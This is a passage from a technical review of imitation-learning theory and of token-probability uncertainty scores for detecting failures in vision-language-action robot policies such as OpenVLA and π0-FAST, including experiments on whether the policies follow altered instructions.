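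This result assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's, and that the set of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the task. The last assumption is reasonable for a VLA, which uses the same parameters at every step. The other two are more doubtful, because people move past a bowl on the left one day and on the right the next, and they may act on something that the current camera image doesn't show. When demonstrators vary and there is a reward at every step, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with $T^2$.

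Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous. The guarantees for discrete actions assume that the learner usually chooses exactly the demonstrator's action, and a policy that outputs a real number almost never does. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct problems in which the error during execution exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor exponential in $T$, even though the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and the effects of any disturbance die out on their own.

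The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, that a learner can't distinguish from the recordings. Each demonstrator's corrections would destabilise the other system, so a learner that imitates well is likely to destabilise one of them. Sending no commands would keep both stable but would imitate the demonstrators poorly. In a simulation of such a problem, sending no commands, or random ones, ended with smaller errors than any learned policy. The theorem covers learners whose action is a smooth function of the current state, plus at most some noise that doesn't depend on the state. Policies that execute chunks of actions, or whose randomness varies strongly with the state, can avoid this result, and so can ordinary imitation if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error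 growth in the worst case.

Token policies are in between, because they choose from a discrete set but move a continuous arm. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse this case. Their bound for variable demonstrators, leaving out constants, is

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + T^2\epsilon_q$$

where $\epsilon_q$ is the rounding error from turning a movement into a token. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. With the bins in the earlier example, rounding shifts a movement by at most 0.08 mm. Over 200 steps, that could add up to 1.6 cm if every shift went the same way and the policy never corrected for it. The bound requires disturbances to die out exponentially and the policy's action probabilities to change gradually from one state to the next. Cao and Xie also show that a learned codebook can round the demonstrations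 accurately and still cause large losses when the robot runs, because two nearly identical movements may get very different codes. Evenly spaced bins prevent this.

| Result | Main assumptions | Extra cost as the task gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | known error rate in the demonstrator's states | up to $T^2$ |
| Ross and colleagues | known error rate in the learner's own states, cheap recovery | $T$ |
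| Foster and colleagues | cross-entropy, a consistent demonstrator among the candidates, shared parameters | none if only success counts, $T$ if every step does |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | continuous actions, a stable system, a smooth and simple learner | exponential in the worst case |
| Cao and Xie | tokens, a stable system, smooth action probabilities | $T$ from limited data, $T^2$ from rounding |

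All five results assume that attempts start in the same kinds of situation as the demonstrations, so they don't cover a scene where, for example, alphabet soup has replaced the salad dressing.

### Why the probabilities can stay high

These bounds are theorems about which actions a policy takes. The explanations for its high confidence have weaker support. By definition, the training loss doesn't constrain the probabilities in unfamiliar states, but this doesn't make them high. Experiments support the explanation that policies rely on recent motion, though mostly in games, driving simulators and small robot policies. The idea that a policy can treat its own actions as evidence about the task rests on an exact calculation for a toy problem. Researchers have tested reliance on a stored history directly on a VLA, but that VLA doesn't produce token probabilities.

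The training loss is an average over recorded images, so it has no term for an image that nobody recorded. Two policies that agree on every demonstration have the same loss, even if one is undecided everywhere else and the other is certain. The network still has to output something when it receives a new image. Its last layer gives each token $v$ a score $z_v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

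$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

This formula does not flatten the distribution when an image is unfamiliar. Suppose there are only two tokens, "left" and "right", and the difference between their scores is proportional to how far the gripper is to the right of the cup. The demonstrations go no further than 1 cm, where the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.95. The difference in scores there is $\ln 19$, about 2.94. If the gripper drifts to 5 cm, where the policy has no data, the difference grows to 14.7 and the probability of "left" rises to 0.9999996.

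In this example, "left" may well be the correct direction back to the cup, so confidence outside the demonstrations isn't always misplaced. A real network is far from linear, and its confidence might fall with distance from the demonstrations. The loss doesn't determine whether confidence rises or falls there, so researchers have to measure it.

Drift can also lead to an image that looks familiar. When the gripper closes on nothing, its fingers may hide the spot where the cup would be, so the camera image resembles those in which a demonstrator was holding the cup. The demonstrators lifted at that point, so the policy gives "lift" a high probability. Even a network that was reliably uncertain about unfamiliar images would be confident here, because the image looks familiar even though no demonstration covered the physical state.

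### Reliance on recent motion

A policy can also learn to predict an action from something that merely accompanies it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can get a low loss by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

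One study added the previous action to the policy's input in simple control tasks and in Atari games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that did not, or never did. In Pong, the extra information lowered both the held-out loss and the score in actual play.

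De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier study of simulated driving, which compared policies with and without a record of the car's recent path. The policy with the record fitted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989. Perplexity is lower when a policy assigns higher probability to the demonstrator's actions. Yet the policy with the record covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

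Such copying can keep confidence high even when a robot arm fails to close its gripper. Suppose that in every demonstration the gripper command is "open" for 30 steps and then "closed" for 30. After an "open" command, the next command is "open" 29 times out of 30, so a policy that looks only at its previous command gives "open" a probability of 0.97. If the software always takes the most probable token, the gripper stays open for the whole attempt, with the same high probability at every step. On the demonstrations, this policy would be wrong only at the moment of the grasp. The arms described earlier that never start fail in much the same way, but the unchanging image causes their repetition.

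*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem when the misleading cue is the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causally confused policies as having a low loss on recordings but performing poorly once they control the system. A policy can pick up such cues without any stored history. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that the robot's current joint positions can be an easier cue than the camera image during transitions between phases of a movement, so policies underuse vision. OpenVLA receives neither joint positions nor earlier commands, so it can pick up such cues only from a single image.

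Not every policy copies its previous actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, first on demonstrations and then on the policy's own rollouts. If the rollouts are easier to predict than the demonstrations, the policy is relying too much on its previous action. On three simulated tasks, older policies that predict actions by regression did this. Diffusion policies relied on the previous action too little, much less than the demonstrators did. The comparison included no policy that generates action tokens, so it doesn't establish which fault, if either, an autoregressive VLA would have.

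### A policy's own choice as evidence about the task

In the copycat problem, the policy learns the wrong cue. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that even a perfect model of the demonstrations can become confident for a bad reason. In its example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

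Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it gives each a probability of 1/2, which is correct. Suppose it picks box 1 at random and then adds this choice to its history. In the recordings, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1$$

and the model now predicts the prize with certainty. But a random choice carries no information about the boxes, and the right probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues get the right answer by treating the model's own action as an intervention, which they write as $do(a)$. This removes the inference from the action back to its causes, so that $P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = 1/2$.

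In a robot version, two identical cups are on the table, and someone off camera told each demonstrator which one to take. A policy that takes its past commands as input goes left or right with equal probability, and the entropy of that choice is 0.69. Once it has gone left, it gives every further command towards the left cup a probability of 1, because every demonstrator who started left went on to take that cup. Half its attempts end with the wrong cup. Averaged over 100 steps with one command token each, the entropy is 0.007 in both failures and successes. A moving window would pick up the uncertain first step, but equally in both.

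The calculation depends on a factor that influenced the expert but is hidden from the model. Ortega and colleagues note that observations are often rich enough to identify the task, which limits the effect. In a VLA, the instruction is supposed to identify the task. If a policy makes little use of the instruction, the task would in effect be hidden from it, though this extension to VLAs is an inference that their paper doesn't demonstrate.

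### Where the error is stored

How an error affects later predictions depends on what the policy receives as input. In an autoregressive policy, errors can pass between the tokens of a single command. During training, the policy predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but when it controls the robot it has to use its own. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen of a predictor that has error rate $\epsilon$ when it receives the correct previous symbol. When it has to use its own output instead, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ symbols is

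$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For seven tokens and an error rate of 1%, this gives 0.27 mistakes instead of 0.07. The formula fits a sequence built from two symbols in which each symbol determines the next. One mistake then makes all the following symbols wrong until another mistake happens to undo it. A predictor could give each of these wrong symbols a probability of 0.99, because each would be correct if the previous one were.

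The tokens in a robot command are rarely linked that tightly, and some dependence between them is useful. If the first token sends the arm left around the bowl, the later tokens should fit a movement to the left. Those later tokens may all have high probabilities even though left and right were almost equally likely at the first token. In OpenVLA, a token error can spread only to later tokens in the same command, while in π0-FAST it can affect a whole second of movement.

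#### Errors in a stored action history

Hu and colleagues built AR-VLA, a policy that keeps a running record of its own past actions and joint states. They describe a feedback loop that this record can create. An unusual action enters the record and makes the next action worse, which takes the robot further from the demonstrations. To weaken the loop, they randomly hide part of the record during training, which forces the policy to use the image and the instruction as well.

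AR-VLA had its lowest error on held-out demonstrations, 2.7, when none of its record of past steps was hidden, but it succeeded in none of 96 simulated attempts. Hiding 60% of the record raised the error to 4.2 and the success rate to 61.5%. Hiding all of it gave an error of 2.9 and a success rate of 28.1%. Overreliance on history may not account for all of this pattern, because an error as low as 2.9 is hard to explain if the record is what makes the demonstrations easy to predict. When the policy had learned not to depend too heavily on the record, lengthening it from one past step to 20 raised the success rate from 36.5% to 61.5%.

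This is direct evidence that a VLA can fit recordings well and still fail completely when its history consists of its own actions, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence was high. AR-VLA outputs continuous actions by regression, so it has no token probabilities, and Hu and colleagues say that an unusual history makes later actions "more unpredictable". A token policy with the same kind of memory might become less certain as it drifts.

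*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in diffusion policies that receive a series of past images. In one simulated task, the robot enters a seven-digit password, so it must track how many buttons it has pressed. A classifier could predict this number from the policy's internal features on expert demonstrations, but was much less accurate on the policy's own rollouts. Its error rose 7.2-fold for policies that predicted 10 actions at a time and 2.9-fold for those that predicted 50.

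Mark and colleagues then trained the policy to represent the number of buttons pressed. This improved the readings on unseen demonstrations, but on the policy's own rollouts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. They conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the histories that a robot can produce. Such a policy could choose its next button confidently because it has lost count, although they didn't measure its confidence.

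#### Errors in the scene alone

OpenVLA and π0-FAST keep no record of earlier control steps, so an error can affect later steps only through the position of the arm and the objects. The policies therefore cannot copy from a stored history, and a small error does no lasting harm if the policy still handles the next image well.

Even when a policy does not receive its earlier commands as input, they can affect its later ones through the image. In the scene with two identical cups, an arm that has moved left appears on the left of the next image. The demonstrators whose arm was there all wanted the left cup, so the policy continues left with a probability close to 1, just as it would if it received its first command as input.

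A policy without memory can also repeat an error indefinitely. For example, the gripper may miss the cup, rise, and return to a position where the camera image is the same as before the attempt. As with the arms that never start, the same image leads to the same commands with the same probabilities. If the arm and the cup respond in the same way, the gripper misses again, and the policy's confidence stays the same however many times this happens.

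## Token scores measured on recorded episodes

A monitor that uses only token probabilities would miss the failure of a gripper that keeps missing the same cup while the policy remains confident. To test whether real failures are this confident, researchers record a policy's token probabilities over hundreds of runs, then check whether a score computed from them ranks failures above successes. For OpenVLA on long tasks, the simplest scores do no better than guessing. Scores based on a stretch of high uncertainty do better, but that may be partly because failed rollouts are longer.

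### Four raw scores on long tasks

*SAFE* tested OpenVLA and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, with 50 rollouts for each of its ten long tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of rollouts and π0-FAST in 60.2%. At each step, *SAFE* computed four scores: the negative log-probability of the least certain token, the average negative log-probability, the highest entropy of any token and the average entropy. It then reduced each score to one number per rollout, using either the maximum or the sum over time, whichever worked better on a tuning set.

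The simulator stops a rollout when the robot succeeds, while a failed rollout always runs to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would therefore separate the two perfectly. To prevent this, the experimenters cut every rollout of a task to the length of that task's shortest rollout.

The experimenters also trained a readout for comparison. It is a network of one or two layers that learns from labelled rollouts, and its input is the vectors in the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into token probabilities. They held out three of the ten tasks from its training and repeated everything with three different choices of held-out tasks. The table gives AUROC in percent, with a range for the two versions of the readout.

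| Score | OpenVLA, seen tasks | OpenVLA, held-out tasks | π0-FAST, seen tasks | π0-FAST, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain token | 50 | 54 | 61 | 69 |
| Average negative log-probability | 44 | 52 | 52 | 58 |
| Highest entropy | 53 | 53 | 47 | 63 |
| Average entropy | 45 | 50 | 51 | 59 |
| Trained readout | 70–73 | 72–73 | 90–93 | 80–84 |

All four raw scores perform close to chance on OpenVLA. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) got the same result with the same four scores in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, where balanced accuracy was 0.49 to 0.53 and guessing gives 0.5. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also found raw scores near chance, as did Godwin. The four scores do somewhat better on π0-FAST, but those figures are unstable. For the highest entropy on held-out tasks, the standard deviation across the three splits was 20 points.

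The readout's results show that the policy's internal state contained information about the outcome that the four scores did not capture. In one rollout, OpenVLA missed its grasp but went on to the placing movement, and the readout raised an alarm. For π0-FAST, the readout predicted 40% of the failures after only the first step, before the robot had done anything wrong, presumably because it had learned to recognise starting scenes in which the policy tends to fail.

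Cutting the rollouts can remove the failure itself. If the quickest success at a task took 200 steps and the robot drops a pot at step 300 of another attempt, the score covers only the first 200 steps, before the accident. This could push all the raw scores towards 50%, but it can't explain why the readout did so much better, because the readout used the same shortened rollouts.

The experimenters avoided this problem on a real robot arm by ending every attempt at a task after the same number of steps. They recorded 30 successes and 30 failures of π0-FAST on each of 13 tasks. The raw scores had AUROCs between 46% and 59%. The better version of the readout reached 87% on seen tasks but only 64% on held-out ones.

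The scores are weak partly because entropy ignores how far apart the bins are, so the experimenters also sampled ten actions per step and measured how much they differed as movements. For OpenVLA, this variance reached an AUROC of 63% on seen tasks and 65% on held-out tasks without any training on outcomes, compared with 45% and 50% for average entropy. The variance of the gripper command alone did almost as well (62% and 64%), so most of the useful variation was probably in whether to open or close the gripper. The policy's output therefore contains some information about failure that is lost by averaging over tokens.

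### Failures that look more certain than successes

An AUROC of 44% means that, in 56% of pairs of one successful and one failed rollout, the success has the higher uncertainty score. The reversal in *SAFE* is too small for a monitor to rely on, though in principle a monitor could raise an alarm when uncertainty is unusually low. Each test set for the seen tasks had about 140 rollouts, so chance alone can easily shift the AUROC by 5 points, and the same score had an AUROC of 52% on held-out tasks.

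*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for a reversal. The study tested OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, another token-based policy, on four simulated tasks with 500 randomly arranged scenes each. It also computed token scores for π0 from an intermediate representation, but π0 doesn't choose its movements from those probabilities. Two engineers watched every success and graded its quality, and a third settled disagreements. A high-quality pick-up went straight to the object without hesitation or drops, while a low-quality one involved long delays or repeated failed attempts.

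Their effect sizes convert directly into the AUROC of average entropy, with each grade of success compared separately against the failures:

| Policy and task | High-quality successes | Medium-quality | Low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, pick up an object | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| OpenVLA, move one object near another | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| SpatialVLA, pick up an object | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
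| SpatialVLA, move one object near another | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| SpatialVLA, put one object in another | 0.63 | 0.47 | too few |
| SpatialVLA, put one object on another | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

For OpenVLA, every value in the table is below 0.5. When the three grades are combined, the AUROC is 0.42 for picking up and 0.40 for moving. The moving figure is based on 69 successes and 431 failures, and chance would typically shift it by only about 0.04, so OpenVLA does seem to have been more certain when it failed at that task. The same may not hold for better policies, because OpenVLA succeeded in at most 13.8% of attempts at any of the four tasks. It succeeded 9 and 6 times on the two placing tasks, too few to conclude anything.

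Valle and colleagues observed that OpenVLA often failed without moving. These attempts received excellent scores on their measures of jerky motion because the arm didn't jerk. A policy confident in its command to hold still would stay confident until time ran out, which would explain the reversed AUROC, although the paper doesn't report token probabilities separately for the motionless attempts. *SAFE* reports similar behavior on LIBERO, where the arm froze or shook around one position in most of OpenVLA's failures.

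SpatialVLA's results suggest that entropy tracks the quality of the movement more than the outcome. Entropy separated its failed pick-ups from clean successes very well (AUROC 0.90) but not from clumsy successes (0.48), so an AUROC can rise simply because a policy's successes become cleaner. Among successes, higher entropy went with lower quality grades in all four tasks, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.60. For OpenVLA, the correlation was 0.44 for picking up and about −0.08 for moving. Demonstrators rarely drop an object and try again, so a clumsy attempt may take the policy into unfamiliar states even if it succeeds.

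Valle and colleagues also computed a score that measures progress by whether the gripper moves closer to the object and then to the object's target position. In OpenVLA's attempts to move one object near another, this score ranked the failure below the success in 88% to 99% of pairs, depending on the grade. The comparison slightly favors the progress score over entropy, because the progress score uses exact positions from the simulator, which also determine what counts as success. Still, it shows that the movements in successful and failed attempts differed clearly, even though the token probabilities tended slightly to rank failures above successes.

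### Uncertainty lost in the average

Raw scores are sometimes well above chance, even for OpenVLA. Tang and colleagues ran it 500 times on each of the four LIBERO suites, using half the rollouts for tuning and half for testing. Their simplest score, entropy averaged over the whole rollout, did well on Spatial and badly on Object and LIBERO-10.

| Suite | Success rate | Average entropy | Highest 70-step average | Fully tuned score |
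|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79.6% | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.936 |
| Object | 68.0% | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.793 |
| Goal | 76.2% | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| LIBERO-10 | 54.2% | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.838 |

The high value on Spatial could come partly from pooling tasks, if the harder tasks also had higher entropy. OpenVLA succeeded in 94% of attempts to fetch a bowl from a cookie box but 50% of attempts to fetch one from a ramekin. Pooling could also hide a signal on LIBERO-10, where task success rates ranged from 22% to 80%, if the harder tasks had lower entropy.

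Tang and colleagues blame the low values on what they call the averaging trap. Suppose a failed rollout lasts 500 steps and has an entropy of 0.30, except for 20 steps at 1.50 while the gripper fumbles. The average is 0.35, and plenty of successes could have an average that high. Using the highest average in a moving window avoids this problem. With a window of 70 steps, the same rollout gets a score of 0.64, which would stand out.

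The fully tuned score adds two kinds of weight. The first depends on whether the commanded movement in a dimension has just changed direction, as it does when an arm shakes. The second makes some dimensions count up to ten times as much as others. With the best settings for LIBERO-10, vertical movement and the gripper had the highest weights, and entropy counted 19 times as much after a change of direction as otherwise. With the tuned settings for Object and Goal, it counted one nineteenth as much. This weakens the paper's explanation that uncertainty matters most when the arm is shaking.

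The tuned score is closer to a very small trained readout than to a raw token score, because an optimiser chose its nine settings by how well they separated successes from failures in the tuning half. The settings partly carried over to other suites. Those tuned on Spatial reached 0.715 on LIBERO-10, compared with 0.468 for the average and 0.838 for settings tuned on LIBERO-10 itself.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. With a threshold chosen on the tuning half, the fully tuned score classified 69.2% of the Object test rollouts correctly, compared with about 68% for predicting success every time.

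If these failures look confident only because entropy is averaged over the whole episode, many of them contain a stretch of high token entropy. Only failures with low scores on both the average and the window would then show no sign of uncertainty in their token entropies. But this holds only if the window score reflects uncertainty related to the failure, and not just the extra length of failed rollouts.

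### How rollout length could inflate the result

The highest window average in an episode tends to increase with the number of windows. Suppose successes last 210 steps, failures last 490, and entropy is unrelated to the outcome. A success then contains three separate 70-step windows and a failure contains seven. If all ten windows are independent and come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest average. The highest is in the failure seven times out of ten, so the AUROC is 0.70 even though the score contains no information about what went wrong.

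That happens to match the 0.699 on LIBERO-10, but the rollout lengths in the example are invented. Real windows overlap, and a rollout with high entropy in one part may have high entropy throughout, which would weaken the effect. Tang and colleagues don't describe any control for length. Testing on held-out rollouts doesn't control for it either, because failures are longer in both halves of the data. The transfer from Spatial to other suites has the same weakness.

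One result counts against the simplest version of this objection. The paper reports that the highest single entropy in a rollout, the average of the top 5% and a smoothed maximum all consistently did worse than the plain average. In the example above, the highest single step would also fall in the failed rollout 70% of the time, because that rollout contains 490 of the 700 steps. If length alone explained the window's success, a plain maximum should have benefited just as much.

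Tang and colleagues say the plain maximum fails because successful rollouts also have short, harmless bursts of entropy while the robot handles objects. If every attempt reaches about the same peak when the robot grasps something, extra steps rarely exceed it, so a longer episode gives a single-step maximum little advantage. A 70-step average, by contrast, is high only if the policy stays uncertain for several seconds, and a robot that has failed and keeps trying until the time limit has many more opportunities for that. The poor result for the plain maximum is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially since the paper gives no figures for it.

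The best window lengths also fit poorly with the idea of a brief spike. On LIBERO-10, the AUROC rose quickly as the window grew from 10 to 50 steps, then stayed about level up to 90 steps, which the paper equates to 4.5 seconds. The fully tuned score used 100 steps, the longest window the search allowed. The window therefore seems to detect a long period of uncertainty, which could come after the failure. A successful rollout has no such aftermath because it ends as soon as the task is complete. Detecting uncertainty after a failure would still help a monitor stop a stuck robot, but it would give no warning before the mistake.

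The plain average can also have this problem, since a failed rollout includes more time after things have gone wrong. That extra time raises the average if the policy is uncertain and lowers it if the robot freezes with high confidence. The first effect may have contributed to the 0.845 on Spatial.

Cutting successes and failures to the same length, as *SAFE* does, would remove the advantage of having more windows. With episodes cut this way, the highest entropy had an AUROC of only 53% for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. But *SAFE* didn't average over a window, and Tang and colleagues didn't cut their rollouts, so neither study shows how well a windowed score works at equal length. The 0.838 is good evidence that token records differ between completed successes and completed failures, but much weaker evidence that the policy became uncertain when it made its mistake.

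### Confidence before and during an attempt

Zollo and Zemel scored each rollout by the average token probability at its first step. Rollout length can't affect this score because it is taken before the robot moves. They tested four token-based policies on the four LIBERO suites, and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of those suites. They treated the score as a forecast of success and compared it with the outcomes. To compute their main measure, expected calibration error, they grouped rollouts by score and averaged the gap between each group's average score and its success rate.

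For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the gap was 0.381. The policy succeeded in 53.2% of attempts, so its average confidence before moving was about 0.91, assuming that it was overconfident in every group. On Object, where it succeeded in 88.0% of attempts, the gap was only 0.060. This doesn't show that the policy could tell good attempts from bad ones on Object. Token probabilities that are always around 0.9 will match the success rate of any suite in which the policy succeeds about 90% of the time. (Tang and colleagues measured only 68.0% success for OpenVLA on Object, so results for that suite may not be comparable between the two studies.)

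A stricter comparison uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the token probabilities scored 0.398, while forecasting the policy's success rate on the suite for every attempt would have scored 0.249. This constant forecast would have beaten the token probabilities in all 22 combinations of policy and suite. It uses success rates that weren't available to the policies, so the result doesn't rule out that their confidence ranked attempts slightly better than chance. But a first-step probability of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of success.

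Confidence became more informative once the robot was moving. For OpenVLA on Spatial, Object and Goal, the gap in average confidence between successful and failed attempts tended to peak about halfway through the attempt and shrink towards the end. Zollo and Zemel attribute the late decline to policies remaining confident in their next movement after a failure, as one would expect if confidence reflects how closely an action fits the training demonstrations.

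Rollout length also complicates this result. Zollo and Zemel measured time as a percentage of each rollout's duration. If a success takes 100 steps and a failure runs to a limit of 220, their halfway points are steps 50 and 110. The halfway comparison may therefore be between a robot that is carrying an object and one that has already dropped it.

In one failed attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, OpenVLA's confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, before the gripper touched the bottle. Confidence stayed low while the robot knocked the bottle over and failed to recover. An alarm triggered by confidence in the lowest tenth of values for that stage would have stopped the robot in time. In another attempt at the same task, confidence dropped below the same threshold during the grasp, but the robot succeeded.

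Average confidence over all the steps so far separated successes from failures better than the current step's confidence did, but the values were still far too high. By the end of the Spatial rollouts, the group with the lowest average confidence almost never succeeded, although its confidence was still high. In one of these failures, the policy would look very confident on its own but might be visibly less confident than in successes of the same task, in which case the episode wouldn't count as a confident failure.

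### Different failures behind one AUROC

A score can have an AUROC near 0.5 and still distinguish many failures from successes. Suppose the arm freezes in half of a policy's failures, with lower entropy than in any success, and shakes in the other half, with higher entropy than in any success. Entropy is then higher for the failure in exactly half of all failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. A threshold could still catch every shaking failure without a false alarm, and a trained readout could learn to flag both extremes. OpenVLA's failures on LIBERO included both freezing and shaking, but *SAFE* doesn't give separate scores for them.

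The mix of failures also differs between policies. On LIBERO, π0-FAST mostly failed through unstable actions that moved the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view. Such movements plausibly come with uncertain tokens, which may be why raw scores worked a little better for π0-FAST than for OpenVLA. If so, the difference comes from how the two policies fail, not from how well each one's confidence reflects its chance of success.

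Some recorded failures may involve no mistake. For *SAFE*, people watched failed rollouts and marked when they would have stepped in. They marked some rollouts only at the end, because the robot seemed to be on the right track but ran out of time. High confidence in such an attempt is hardly an error, but the AUROC counts it the same way as confidence in grasping the wrong object.

None of the four studies reports how often the robot took the wrong object or carried out a different instruction. Such failures may be rare in the standard LIBERO suites, where test scenes closely match training scenes. The low scores on LIBERO-10 may therefore reflect missed grasps and stuck arms more than disregarded instructions. The Goal suite is an exception, because only the instruction distinguishes its ten tasks.

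A saved rollout isn't enough to determine the cause of a confident failure. If OpenVLA reaches for the wrong drawer with low entropy, it may not have used the instruction, or it may have used the instruction but misjudged where the drawer was.

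## Experiments that change the instruction

Rerunning the wrong-drawer attempt with different words would show whether OpenVLA had used the instruction. If the arm makes a different movement that is also wrong, the words affected the movement, but not in the right way. Several groups have run such tests, mostly on policies that don't generate action tokens, so they recorded where the arm went but not how certain the policy was.

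### Taking the words away

The simplest experiment gives the policy no instruction. Fang and colleagues did this with three policies on the standard LIBERO suites. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a flow-based policy without any instructions and compared it with the same design trained normally. Each cell below gives the success rate in percent, first with instructions and then without them.

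| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | Flow-based policy trained with or without words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 / 83.2 | 96.8 / 28.0 | 98.8 / 68.2 | 97.8 / 90.2 |
| Object | 98.4 / 98.2 | 98.8 / 26.8 | 98.2 / 56.6 | 98.8 / 99.6 |
| Goal | 97.9 / 10.0 | 95.8 / 3.4 | 98.0 / 10.2 | 97.4 / 9.8 |
| Long | 94.5 / 85.0 | 85.2 / 15.6 | 92.4 / 71.6 | 92.0 / 86.0 |
| Average | 97.1 / 69.1 | 94.2 / 18.5 | 96.9 / 51.7 | 96.5 / 71.4 |

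The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene. In the other suites, each scene has a single task, so the image is enough to identify it. A policy that always carried out the same task in the Goal suite would succeed in 10% of attempts, and three of the four policies have almost exactly that success rate.

The same is nearly true of RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. Averaged over 24 tasks, the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without words succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the normal version. The comparison shows that the words are almost unnecessary in these datasets. Lian and colleagues go further and conclude that standard policies often ignore language, but a policy that receives both the image and the words could still use either.

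Another test by Lian and colleagues suggests that policies learn to use the words when the data give them some reason to. On two large collections of real-robot recordings, the policy without words finished training with an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full policy. The words reduced the loss by more than a third, although Lian and colleagues call the two values comparable. In SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look different from the recordings, the policy without words almost never succeeded, while a standard policy of the same design succeeded 55.2% of the time.

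An empty instruction tests the trained policy itself, but it is also an unusual input that may disrupt the network. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that SmolVLA succeeded in 89.2% of attempts on the Object suite with the right instruction and in none of 500 with an empty one. It also failed every time with a single-token prompt. OpenVLA-OFT could do the tasks from the same scenes alone, so SmolVLA probably failed more because of the unusual input than because it didn't know what to fetch. The low figures for π0 could have the same cause. A drop in success without an instruction can therefore overstate how much a policy uses the meaning of the words.

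The size of the drop also depends on the setup. Grant and colleagues tested π0.5 on the Object suite without an instruction, using one fixed starting position per task, and measured 31.6% success, compared with 56.6% in the table. When they put "do not" in front of the instruction, π0.5 carried out the forbidden task in 29 of 30 attempts, slightly more often than with the original instruction.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

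Giving the policy an instruction for a different but feasible task is a harder test, because the policy must use the instruction to succeed. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), a benchmark of 50 tasks set in familiar LIBERO scenes, each with an instruction that the policies rarely or never saw in that scene during training. Some tasks involve an object that was previously only in the background, some involve an object the policy had never seen, and some require a longer sequence of steps. Over 50 attempts per task, they recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether it touched the object from the original training task, and which task the policy completed, if any. One attempt can count as touching both objects.

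| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched training object | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

Results differed widely between kinds of task, which the averages don't show. When the requested object was a background object in a Spatial scene, π0 touched it in 70.9% of attempts, but in the Object scenes π0 touched the requested object in only 6.0% of attempts.

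Once OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 had touched the wrong object, they rarely failed to complete the old task with it. The camera images stay familiar throughout such an attempt, so nothing in them makes the policy uncertain.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same pattern with other policies. In the Object scenes, they replaced the target in the instruction with another visible, reachable object. π0.5 went for the original target in 86.5% of attempts and the requested one in 13.0%. For GR00T N1.7, a policy from Nvidia, the figures were 96.5% and 1.3%. Two policies that also learn to predict future camera images did no better. With real robots in six scenes, π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of attempts and GR00T in 94.2%.

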